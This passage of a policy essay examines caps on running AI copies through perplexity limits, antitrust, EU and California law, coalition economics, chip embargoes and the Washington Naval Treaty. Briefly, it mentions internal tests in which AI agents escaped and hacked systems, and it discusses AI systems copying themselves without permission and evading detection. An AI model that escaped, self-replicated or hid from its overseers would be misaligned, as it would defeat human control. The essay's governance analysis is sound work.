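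Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage, and they could also use the time to find better training methods.

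A perplexity limit could miss much of the progress in AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it is true of them, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

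Companies could also game the perplexity measure, perhaps with a very simple trick. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text then makes the model's perplexity infinite, so it looks incapable but is nearly as useful as before. Auditors would spot this trick, but probably not every subtler one. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

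Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it. Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that then broke the limit could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit, much as a company with spare chips could under a copying cap.

The dispute suggests that a copying cap should count something that a company can't easily understate. The total computing power used to run models is harder to understate than the number of copies, which a company can lower without reducing the work done by giving one process the work of ten. The total should include both internal research and customer service, or companies would move copies to whichever use wasn't counted, as they might move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

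### Competition law

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American competition law allows companies to make the same choice independently, so the subscribers need to show there was an agreement.

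A copying cap that companies negotiated among themselves would be easier to attack than public statements. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself. In the example above, the cap on both companies raises both prices and profits by 20%. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

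AI companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. According to the Associated Press, he had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

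Guidance might be enough to let companies share safety research, but it would be a weak basis for a copying cap because it doesn't bind courts or stop customers from suing. If a law set the cap, each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

Lawmakers would still have to decide how to divide the permitted copies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Allowances based on current size would weaken that competition by protecting the largest companies from newcomers. Equal allowances would avoid this, but a large company might set up subsidiaries to claim several, so the law would need to treat companies under common ownership as one.

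### What the EU and California could already do

The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some of the powers they would need to enforce a cap. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based, so they can't escape it just by moving their data centres.

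The EU's AI Act sets no limit on the number of copies. It lets the Commission consider how many users a model has when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", and requires providers to reduce such risks. The Commission might argue that running too many copies is such a risk, but a company would surely challenge a cap based on that argument alone.

The fines might also be too small. In the earlier example, B has a turnover of $5.5 billion when it cheats, so a fine of 3% would be $165 million, little more than half of what it gains by cheating. Losing access to the EU market could hurt B more. If a quarter of its profit came from the EU, exclusion would cost it about $375 million a year, unless it could sell the same work elsewhere.

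The Commission may have no authority over copies that a company uses only for its own research. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the internal tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems. If they are right, a company could probably use the same exemption for the copies most likely to produce a decisive lead.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their own safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects certain employees who report violations. If a company included a copying cap in its framework, the state could penalise it for exceeding the cap. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

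Dean and Larsen suggest a similar use of SB 53 for their reports on computing power. They would first put the reports in companies' frameworks, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, since few would want to risk signing a false report by accident. The liability would not stop executives willing to lie.

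A binding cap would therefore need a new law that sets the limit, applies it to everything a company runs at home or abroad, including on rented chips, and lets inspectors order the company to shut down extra copies at once. The law would also need larger fines. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching B, the fine would have to be at least $333 million, or about 6% of B's turnover, to outweigh the gain from cheating.

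Amodei's proposed federal legislation would provide part of this by letting the government block both a model's release and its use inside a company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because the science of assessing AI risks is immature. With a copying cap, lawmakers would have that argument when they set the limit, and inspectors would only have to check whether a company had exceeded it.

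## Whether a cap kept by only some actors favours the least restrained

Some capable companies and states would probably stay outside a cap on AI copies at first, and some members might cheat. If these actors multiply their copies while everyone else holds back, the cap could favour the least restrained actors. This risk depends on how fast the outsiders and cheats can grow, which the other members may be able to partly control.

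### How growth rates change shares

The replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to follow the make-up of a population, makes this worry precise. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ the growth rate of that type, and f̄ the average growth rate of the whole population. Then the share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly. The change is also proportional to the type's current share, so a rare type gains share slowly at first, even if it is growing fast.

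Suppose, for illustration, that compliers run 90% of the world's AI copies and increase them 1.2-fold a year, because the cap rises slowly. Defectors run the other 10% and increase theirs 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of defectors' copies to compliers' copies starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of about 2.1 (2.5/1.2) each year, so defectors run half of all copies after about three years.

Now suppose an embargo on chips holds the defectors to 1.1-fold growth. They still add copies every year, but their share falls.

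| Years | Defectors' share with 2.5-fold growth | Defectors' share with 1.1-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 81.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 4.4% |

Recruiting more members makes less difference than one might expect. If compliers started with 99% of the copies instead of 90%, defectors growing 2.5-fold a year would still hold half of them in a little over six years. Getting nine tenths of the holdouts to sign therefore delays this by about three years. Controlling the supply of chips can reverse the trend, so the result depends on who controls what growth requires as well as on how many actors sign.

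An embargo that starts late also takes longer to work. If it began after three years, when the defectors already had half the copies, their share would take another 25 years to fall back to 10%. The embargo also has to keep the defectors growing more slowly than the members. If the members froze their numbers, defectors growing 1.1-fold a year would gain share again and reach half in about 23 years.

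Actors who keep the cap can end up with a smaller share of the total even if their own number of copies never falls, because others are growing faster. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this way from running out of resources and dying out, but he doubts that the slower-growing group could stop a much larger rival from taking its property in the long run.

The equation leaves out a lot, including how growth rates change as actors run short of chips or customers. A group with half the copies also doesn't necessarily do half the useful work.

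### When a few defectors can take over

Game theorists say a strategy can "invade" a population if it spreads when only a few members use it. With the payoffs given earlier, whether exceeding a cap can invade depends on the game. Suppose many actors deal with each other in random pairs, and the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, exceeding the cap always has the higher payoff, so defection can spread from a single actor to the whole population. In chicken, defection also spreads from a tiny share of actors, but stops at about 78%. In the stag hunt, it dies out unless more than a third of actors defect at the start.

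Stag-hunt payoffs protect a cap only if owners recognise the risk of catastrophe and act on it. In a stag hunt, exceeding the cap is a bad choice because it makes a catastrophe more likely. But the catastrophe would hit everyone, and until it happens, the danger doesn't slow the growth of the defector's copies relative to anyone else's. Owners who ignore the danger will therefore keep growing and gain share from those who understand it and hold back.

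A cap is harder to undermine when the actors outside it depend on its members. A small group of outsiders probably has to buy its chips, rent its data centres and find many of its customers among the members, who can refuse to deal with it and lose little business. This protection weakens as the outsiders multiply, because they can trade more with each other and may become a large enough market to support their own chip factories. An embargo could therefore work while there are few outsiders, but mostly hurt the members once the number of outsiders passes some threshold.

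### What outsiders gain from other people's restraint

Climate policy has a similar problem, which economists call carbon leakage. When some countries make it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, factories may move to countries that don't. Lower demand for coal and oil in the restricted countries also makes those fuels cheaper elsewhere. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the restricted countries divided by the reduction inside them. In the earlier example, company A gave up 40,000 AI copies and company B added 40,000, so the leakage rate was 100%.

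Estimates for carbon are much lower. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled results from 25 studies, most of them simulations. Leakage rates typically ran from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. Charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods reduced the average to 6%.

The evidence from past emissions limits is mixed. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon content of their imports from countries without targets by about 8%. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had driven emissions abroad. But that market gave factories many free permits, so it was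 a weak test of what a strict limit would do.

AI work could move outside a cap faster than steelmaking could, because a data centre can serve customers on another continent without shipping anything. But the data centre needs spare chips, and chips are much scarcer than places to build a steelworks.

Even a low leakage rate would be more serious for a copying cap than for a climate policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate policy with 14% leakage still achieves 86% of its aim. Supporters of a copying cap also care who has the copies. Suppose members run 90 of every 100 copies and halve their number to 45. With 14% leakage, outsiders go from 10 copies to about 16. The total drops by almost 40%, but the outsiders' share rises from 10% to 27%. About half of that rise would happen without leakage, because the members' cut alone takes the outsiders'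 share to 18%.

### Why treaties stay small and how clubs grow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty if nobody could force them to. He defined an agreement as self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such agreements usually attract few countries or achieve little when cooperation would bring large benefits.

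A small example, built on the same logic, shows why. Suppose ten states can each give up some AI growth to reduce a danger they all share. Each unit a state gives up is worth 1 to every state, and giving up q units costs that state q²/2. A state acting alone gives up one unit. If k states form a coalition and do what is best for the group, each gives up k units. Their payoffs are then

- member: k²/2 + 10 − k
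- outsider: k² + 10 − k − ½

With no coalition, each of the ten states gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten join, each gets 50. But a state that leaves while the other nine carry on gets 81.5, because it still enjoys most of the safety and bears almost none of the burden. Others then have the same reason to leave. The largest stable coalition has three members, who get 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 15.5 each.

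All ten states will stay in the agreement only if they would lose at least 31.5 by leaving. The others could impose a penalty of that size or provide benefits worth that much to members only. A cap on copying AI could need a larger penalty or larger benefits, since outsiders would gain an advantage over their rivals as well as benefiting from the cap's safety without following it.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested penalties of this kind in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. No coalition that made more than minimal cuts was stable without a tariff, but a modest tariff could keep a large coalition together. Higher carbon prices required larger tariffs, so a strict copying cap would presumably need larger rewards or penalties than a loose one.

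Governments have used trade this way before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country joined. Carbon dioxide is harder to control because nearly all economic activity produces it. AI chips look more like the ozone chemicals because few companies make them, buyers badly want them, and sellers can refuse to supply them.

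### A coalition that controls the chips

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt to dangerous AI development must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

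The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition can succeed before everyone has joined if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The team says outsiders without large numbers of chips could not train leading models in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive cost. The limit on running models bears directly on a copying cap, because an outsider would multiply its copies by running existing models.

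The coalition would reward members with access to its computing clusters, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. It would ban imports of AI services from non-members, because these might undercut companies that pay for safety and inspections. The arrangement resembles Nordhaus's club, with computing power as the main reward. A state that left would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, so it could not acquire chips as a member and keep using them after leaving.

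The team concedes that under partial adoption, the most cautious actors slow down "while the reckless race ahead". It also warns that members could secretly move research to countries without inspectors, and that researchers could move too. Since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful could help an outsider a lot. The draft would therefore forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, and fund safer work for former AI developers.

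### Could China supply the outsiders?

The coalition's strength depends heavily on whether China joins. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14% were in China. A coalition of the two countries would leave about 11% outside, close to the 10% in the worked example, and the outsiders would have almost no way to make more. The paper favours a coalition of democracies that would compete with China, in which case the largest outsider would have its own chip industry.

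China's AI chip industry is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Using assumptions that favoured Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations projects that the company's output will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

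Other figures suggest the opposite. SemiAnalysis calculates that if Chinese factories devoted all their advanced capacity to Huawei's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, they could make tens of millions a year. The dies also need memory to be useful, but Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow towards 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to largely replace American ones at home, though a 90% share could still be a small number of chips if the market is short of them.

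The comparisons with Nvidia also assume that Nvidia keeps expanding, which it might not do under a strict cap. Suppose the members own 100 units of computing power and stop adding more. At the recent pace of 2.6-fold growth a year, they would otherwise have added 160 units in the next year. If Nvidia had made all of those, Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's would be about 6 units. If Huawei then doubled its output every year, its total output would match the members' stock in about four years, or about six if it started at 1% of Nvidia's output.

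This rough calculation ignores both the chips China already has and the ones that wear out. It suggests that if a coalition's cap allowed no growth, an embargo on China would protect the coalition for several years, but not decades. The coalition would be much safer if China joined or if the cap let members grow a little.

### Chips that outsiders already own

An embargo can't take away chips that outsiders bought before it began, but a few companies own most of the world's stock. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power it could track at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government could bring most of the stock under a cap, including many of the chips these companies keep abroad.

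The MIRI team expects the remaining chips to matter less each year as they break or become obsolete. Companies usually replace AI hardware after three to six years. If chips lasted five years, outsiders who could buy no more would lose about a fifth of their original stock in the first year.

The number of copies could still rise without new hardware. If models became three times as efficient over that year, outsiders could run 2.4 times as many copies on four fifths of the chips, almost matching the defectors' 2.5-fold growth in the first example.

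As with hidden chips, better software raises the outsiders' share if members cap the number of copies, but not if they cap computing power. An embargo therefore works much better with a cap on computing power than with a cap on copies.

### Models that anyone can download

An outsider also needs a model to copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run as many copies as their chips allow. A coalition can stop publishing new models, but it can't recall the ones people have already downloaded. Outsiders would therefore start with good models even if every leading developer joined.

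Open-weight models could also let thousands of small chip owners run agents outside the cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a model needs eight chips and can serve 100 agents at once, an owner with 16 chips could run 200 agents without monitoring. A million agents would take 5,000 such owners and 80,000 chips. This would be a serious gap in a cap on small companies, but 80,000 chips is a small number compared with the millions in large data centres.

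A bigger danger is that an outsider could keep improving a published model and release the result, which every other outsider could then use for free. Members could legally run the better model too, but under a fixed allowance they could not increase the number of copies they ran, while outsiders could. The coalition's control of chips would still limit this, so open-weight models weaken the coalition argument without defeating it.

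### Objections to the selection argument

One objection to the comparison with biology is that AI copies don't reproduce by themselves. Their owners decide which models to run, and can test them, change them or switch them off. A company that finds its model behaving badly can replace every copy in a day, while natural selection needs many generations. Five companies own most of the computing power, so a few of their decisions could outweigh any evolutionary trend.

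The usual reply is that selection also acts on the owners. A company that picks its models for safety may earn less than one that picks them for profit, and so have less money for chips. Similarly, dog breeders choose which dogs have puppies, but they need customers to stay in business. I think the reply is right where owners compete freely, but a cap could weaken this pressure, because owners gain less from carelessness if extra profit can't buy extra copies.

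Some AI systems might copy themselves without anyone's permission. They would have to get chips, pay for them and avoid the police, and the more copies they ran, the easier they would be to detect. Without a cap, they would normally fall far behind companies with much more hardware. A cap would narrow that gap by holding the companies back, and penalties would not deter a system with no owner. But governments that could enforce a cap on companies could probably use the same chip registers and inspections against unauthorised copies.

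Another objection is that exact copies don't vary, so selection has nothing to work on. The replicator equation supports this up to a point. If each type's growth rate stays constant, the population's average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates:

df̄/dt = Var(f).

If every group grows at the same rate, none gains on the others. Bostrom agrees that careful checking could make copying errors negligible, but he points out that learning, upgrades and new combinations of parts can still produce differences. The differences can also lie entirely between owners. In the worked example, the defectors would take over even if every copy ran the same model, because their owners bought more chips.

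The strongest reason to doubt that fast-growing actors must win is that governments can tax them, break them up or cut off their electricity. Bostrom notes that people and AI agents can form alliances, which plants and most animals can't, so the less efficient side in a struggle for resources won't necessarily die out. For example, actors who keep the cap and hold 90% of the copies could act together against those who break it and hold 10%.

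But they would have to act early, and a government may not want to suppress a company that pays a lot of tax or supplies its army. Rival states might even each protect their own fast growers from the others. Nobody has measured selection among AI owners under a cap, so its strength is unknown. The objections show that a takeover by the least restrained is avoidable, but most ways to avoid it require someone to control chips, money or electricity.

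### The Paris Call

A list of members can reveal little about control, as a declaration signed in November 2026 shows. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

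The later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) cites the Canadian prime minister's office as saying the declaration remains open to new signatories.

The United States has three quarters of the advanced clusters and China has 14%, so the signing governments can host only about a tenth between them. But one of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, whose machines every maker of leading chips needs. In a coalition that restricted chip supplies, the Dutch signature could matter more than those of many countries with larger populations.

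The Paris Call doesn't use that power. Companies promise to disclose risks, share warnings about serious incidents and keep the means to shut down models they control, including those they use internally. Shutdown mechanisms would be useful under a copying cap, but the declaration doesn't limit copies or computing power, give members special access to chips or penalise outsiders. Developers acknowledge that users may remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open development.

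Signing requires so little restraint that Google and Meta gain hardly any advantage by staying out. A binding cap with the same members would make staying out more advantageous. Google, which holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, could take on the customers that OpenAI and Anthropic had to turn away.

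## How the Washington Naval Treaty held and then failed

Unlike the Paris Call, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set numerical limits, and rival great powers accepted unequal limits on the weapons they valued most. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) until the end of 1936. Warships are very different from software, so any lesson for a cap on AI copies is by analogy.

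### The terms

The treaty set a total for each navy and named the capital ships that navy could keep (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Capital ships kept at first | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 81,000 |
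| France | 175,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals applied to replacements, so a navy could start above its limit, as Britain did with 580,450 tons. American naval advisers had hoped for 820,000 tons, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1995), but had to settle for 36% less.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, members could not start building any for ten years, and after that they could replace a ship only once it was 20 years old. Britain, Japan and the United States also had to dispose of every capital ship that was not on the treaty's list of ships they could keep, including those under construction. The owner had to remove each ship's guns, ammunition and either engines or side armour within six months, and normally had to sink it or break it up within 18 months.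 The three countries agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships in all, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023).

The treaty also blocked some ways around the limits. Members could not build oversized warships for other countries or transfer warships to foreign navies. In peacetime, they could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to six-inch calibre.

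A member had to give two years' notice to leave, and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. One member's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so no country would have to keep the limits while another ignored them. The treaty set no penalties for cheating.

### Why Japan accepted less

The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage, but the Japanese navy wanted 70%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Officers in both navies thought it could matter in a war.

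Japan's navy accepted a lower ratio than it wanted because it expected to do worse in a building race. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes a message from senior officers in Tokyo to Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation. The officers still considered a 70% ratio essential, but they feared that a failed conference would start a fiercer building contest, and thought it "obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". Katō had already concluded that Japan couldn't afford the fleet it was planning. He told colleagues that the ratio would benefit Japan by restraining the stronger powers.

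Jon T. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, estimated in 1991 that Japan would have had about 55% of American capital-ship strength without an agreement. If that is right, the 60% allowed by the treaty was better than Japan could expect from a race. The threat of a race was also believable. President Warren Harding had said privately that the United States would race the other powers if they refused to agree.

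Japan also got the United States and Britain to join it in freezing naval bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. The historian Roger Dingman, in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that an American fleet crossing the ocean without forward bases would arrive weaker. A smaller Japanese fleet fighting near home would therefore have a better chance. Japan accepted fewer ships partly because the treaty made it harder for the United States to use its larger fleet.

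American codebreakers also helped by reading the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates the lowest ratio it would accept. But John Ferris, in a commentary published with Webster in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, thinks the Americans might have got their ratio anyway, because they had a strong bargaining position and *The New York Times* had already guessed how far Japan would go.

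### Checking the limits without inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Instead, each government had to tell the others when it authorised, started and completed a replacement ship, and give the ship's tonnage, length, width and depth in the water. Engineers can estimate a ship's weight from its dimensions, so a government that understated the tonnage would probably have to lie about the dimensions too.

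Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, also gathered information. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a study of American intelligence on Japan, describes their visits to the naval dockyard at Sasebo. In 1931 a Japanese officer discussed how torpedo tubes were arranged on submarines and volunteered that the navy lacked a good paint for keeping hulls clean. By 1936, after Japan had decided to leave the treaty, the attaché reported that he had learned nothing of value.

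Public records were often more useful than visits. In 1937, American analysts compiled an almost entirely correct list of Japan's fleet from naval budgets alone. They were much worse at judging what the ships could do. Japanese cruisers and destroyers could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in a battle as American intelligence believed.

Codebreaking helped governments negotiate limits more than it helped them check compliance. At the London naval conference in 1930, British codebreakers deciphered 397 messages, which revealed the delegations' bargaining positions. Interception also yielded technical information at least once, in 1936, when American listeners picked up the speed trials of the rebuilt Japanese battleship *Nagato*.

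Secret monitoring can also damage an agreement if it becomes public. In 1931 the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley published a book revealing that the United States had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference. Ferris thinks the revelation made the treaty look illegitimate in Japan and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the liberals who had supported it.

### What the cheats gained

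The best-known violation involved the cruiser *Mogami* and its three sister ships, which Japan announced at 8,500 tons each. Pyke, drawing on specialist histories of the Japanese fleet, reports that the design itself was 1,000 tons too heavy. The finished *Mogami* displaced 11,169 tons, 31% more than announced. That figure is for "normal" displacement. The treaty used "standard" displacement, which excludes fuel, so the excess by its measure was probably somewhat smaller. After Japan rebuilt the ships, they displaced nearly 13,000 tons.

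If all four ships were overweight by the same amount, they gave Japan about 10,700 undeclared tons. That was 11% of its later light cruiser allowance, but only 1.4% of the total tonnage its treaties permitted.

Japan also planned from the start to replace the *Mogami* class's 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones if it left the treaties, which would turn light cruisers into heavy ones. In April 1940 the American attaché correctly reported that Japan had made the change. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it already believed the ships couldn't bear the weight.

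Some of the extra weight was unintentional. Japanese admirals kept demanding more weapons and speed than their designers could fit into the permitted tonnage. An earlier cruiser, *Yūbari*, came out 419 tons over its planned weight, an error of nearly 14%. *Mogami*'s welded hull buckled during its first sea trials in 1935, and the navy had to rebuild it.

Other countries besides Japan also exceeded the limits. Hoffman says the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each 3,000 tons over the limit, and Pyke notes that Italy knowingly broke the limits with its *Zara*-class cruisers. Hoffman finds no indication that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers decided any battle in the Second World War.

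Japan started building the 64,000-ton battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after the limits had expired, so it did not break the treaty, though people sometimes cite it as another violation. The design work began earlier, in 1934 according to Hoffman and 1935 according to Pyke. The treaty restricted building battleships but not designing them, so Japan could legally shorten the time it would need once the limits ended.

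### The race moves to cruisers

Delegates at Washington wanted to limit smaller warships as well, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight those submarines. According to Fanning, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a compromise that limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty therefore restricted the size of a cruiser but not the number a country could build.

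Navies soon began building cruisers close to the maximum size. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. Japan therefore had 138% of the American tonnage in modern cruisers, although the treaty limited it to 60% in capital ships. The Japanese historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, says Japan's navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships.

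The treaty probably did not cause the whole cruiser race. American naval planners had proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the Washington conference, because they wanted ships that could cross the Pacific without refuelling. But cruisers became more important when countries could no longer build battleships.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 ended without agreement, partly because Britain and the United States disagreed on the size and number of cruisers. They reached a deal at London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* extended the halt on new battleships until the end of 1936 and capped smaller warships in four classes.

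| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The 60% limit on heavy cruisers was the hardest for Japan to accept. To soften it, the United States agreed to delay the last three of its 18 cruisers, so that Japan would have about 72% of the American tonnage in 1935. But Japan's share would then fall in the following years, just as the parties were due to renegotiate.

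France and Italy stayed outside these limits. The treaty therefore let a member increase its tonnage if it thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security. That member had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. A copying cap that only some firms and states adopt could use a similar rule, so that members could respond to an outsider's expansion without abandoning the cap.

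The new treaty left room for evasion because it separated heavy cruisers from light ones by gun size. Japan had no heavy-cruiser allowance left, so it designed the *Mogami* class as light cruisers whose guns it could quickly replace with larger ones.

### How the limits ended

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the London treaty through against the opposition of the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Katō Kanji, who had sworn revenge when Japan accepted the 60% ratio at Washington. Soon after the treaty won final approval in Tokyo, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died months later. Over the next few years, Katō's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

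Japan then demanded the same limits as Britain and the United States. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. Japan had built some cruisers that broke the rules, but it ended the system by withdrawing lawfully, which is also how several nuclear treaties later ended.

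Britain, the United States and France agreed on a replacement treaty in 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. An escalator clause let them raise these limits if an outsider built larger ships. As rumours spread about Japan's new battleships, they used the clause to raise the limits to 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan left partly because its leaders no longer believed in the threat that had persuaded them to join. They knew that American industry could build far more ships, but doubted that American politicians would pay for them. At first, President Franklin Roosevelt seemed to prove them right, because even after the walkout he restrained American building to try to bring Japan back.

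The United States changed its policy in the late 1930s and began building a fleet that Japan could not match. This gave Japan a reason to attack before the new ships were ready. Costlow quotes a Japanese government document from September 1941, which predicted that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The United States eventually outbuilt Japan, but it had started too late to prevent the attack.

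Dingman also points to a change in economic thinking. In the 1920s, governments expected cuts in military spending to make their countries more prosperous. By the mid-1930s, they had found that government spending, even on warships, could revive a depressed economy.

### Did the treaty favour the defector?

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, uses the treaty to warn the United States against signing a binding AI agreement. It says the treaty only changed the form of the competition, in a way that "favored the party willing to defect". When Japan left, the other members had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan no longer observed.

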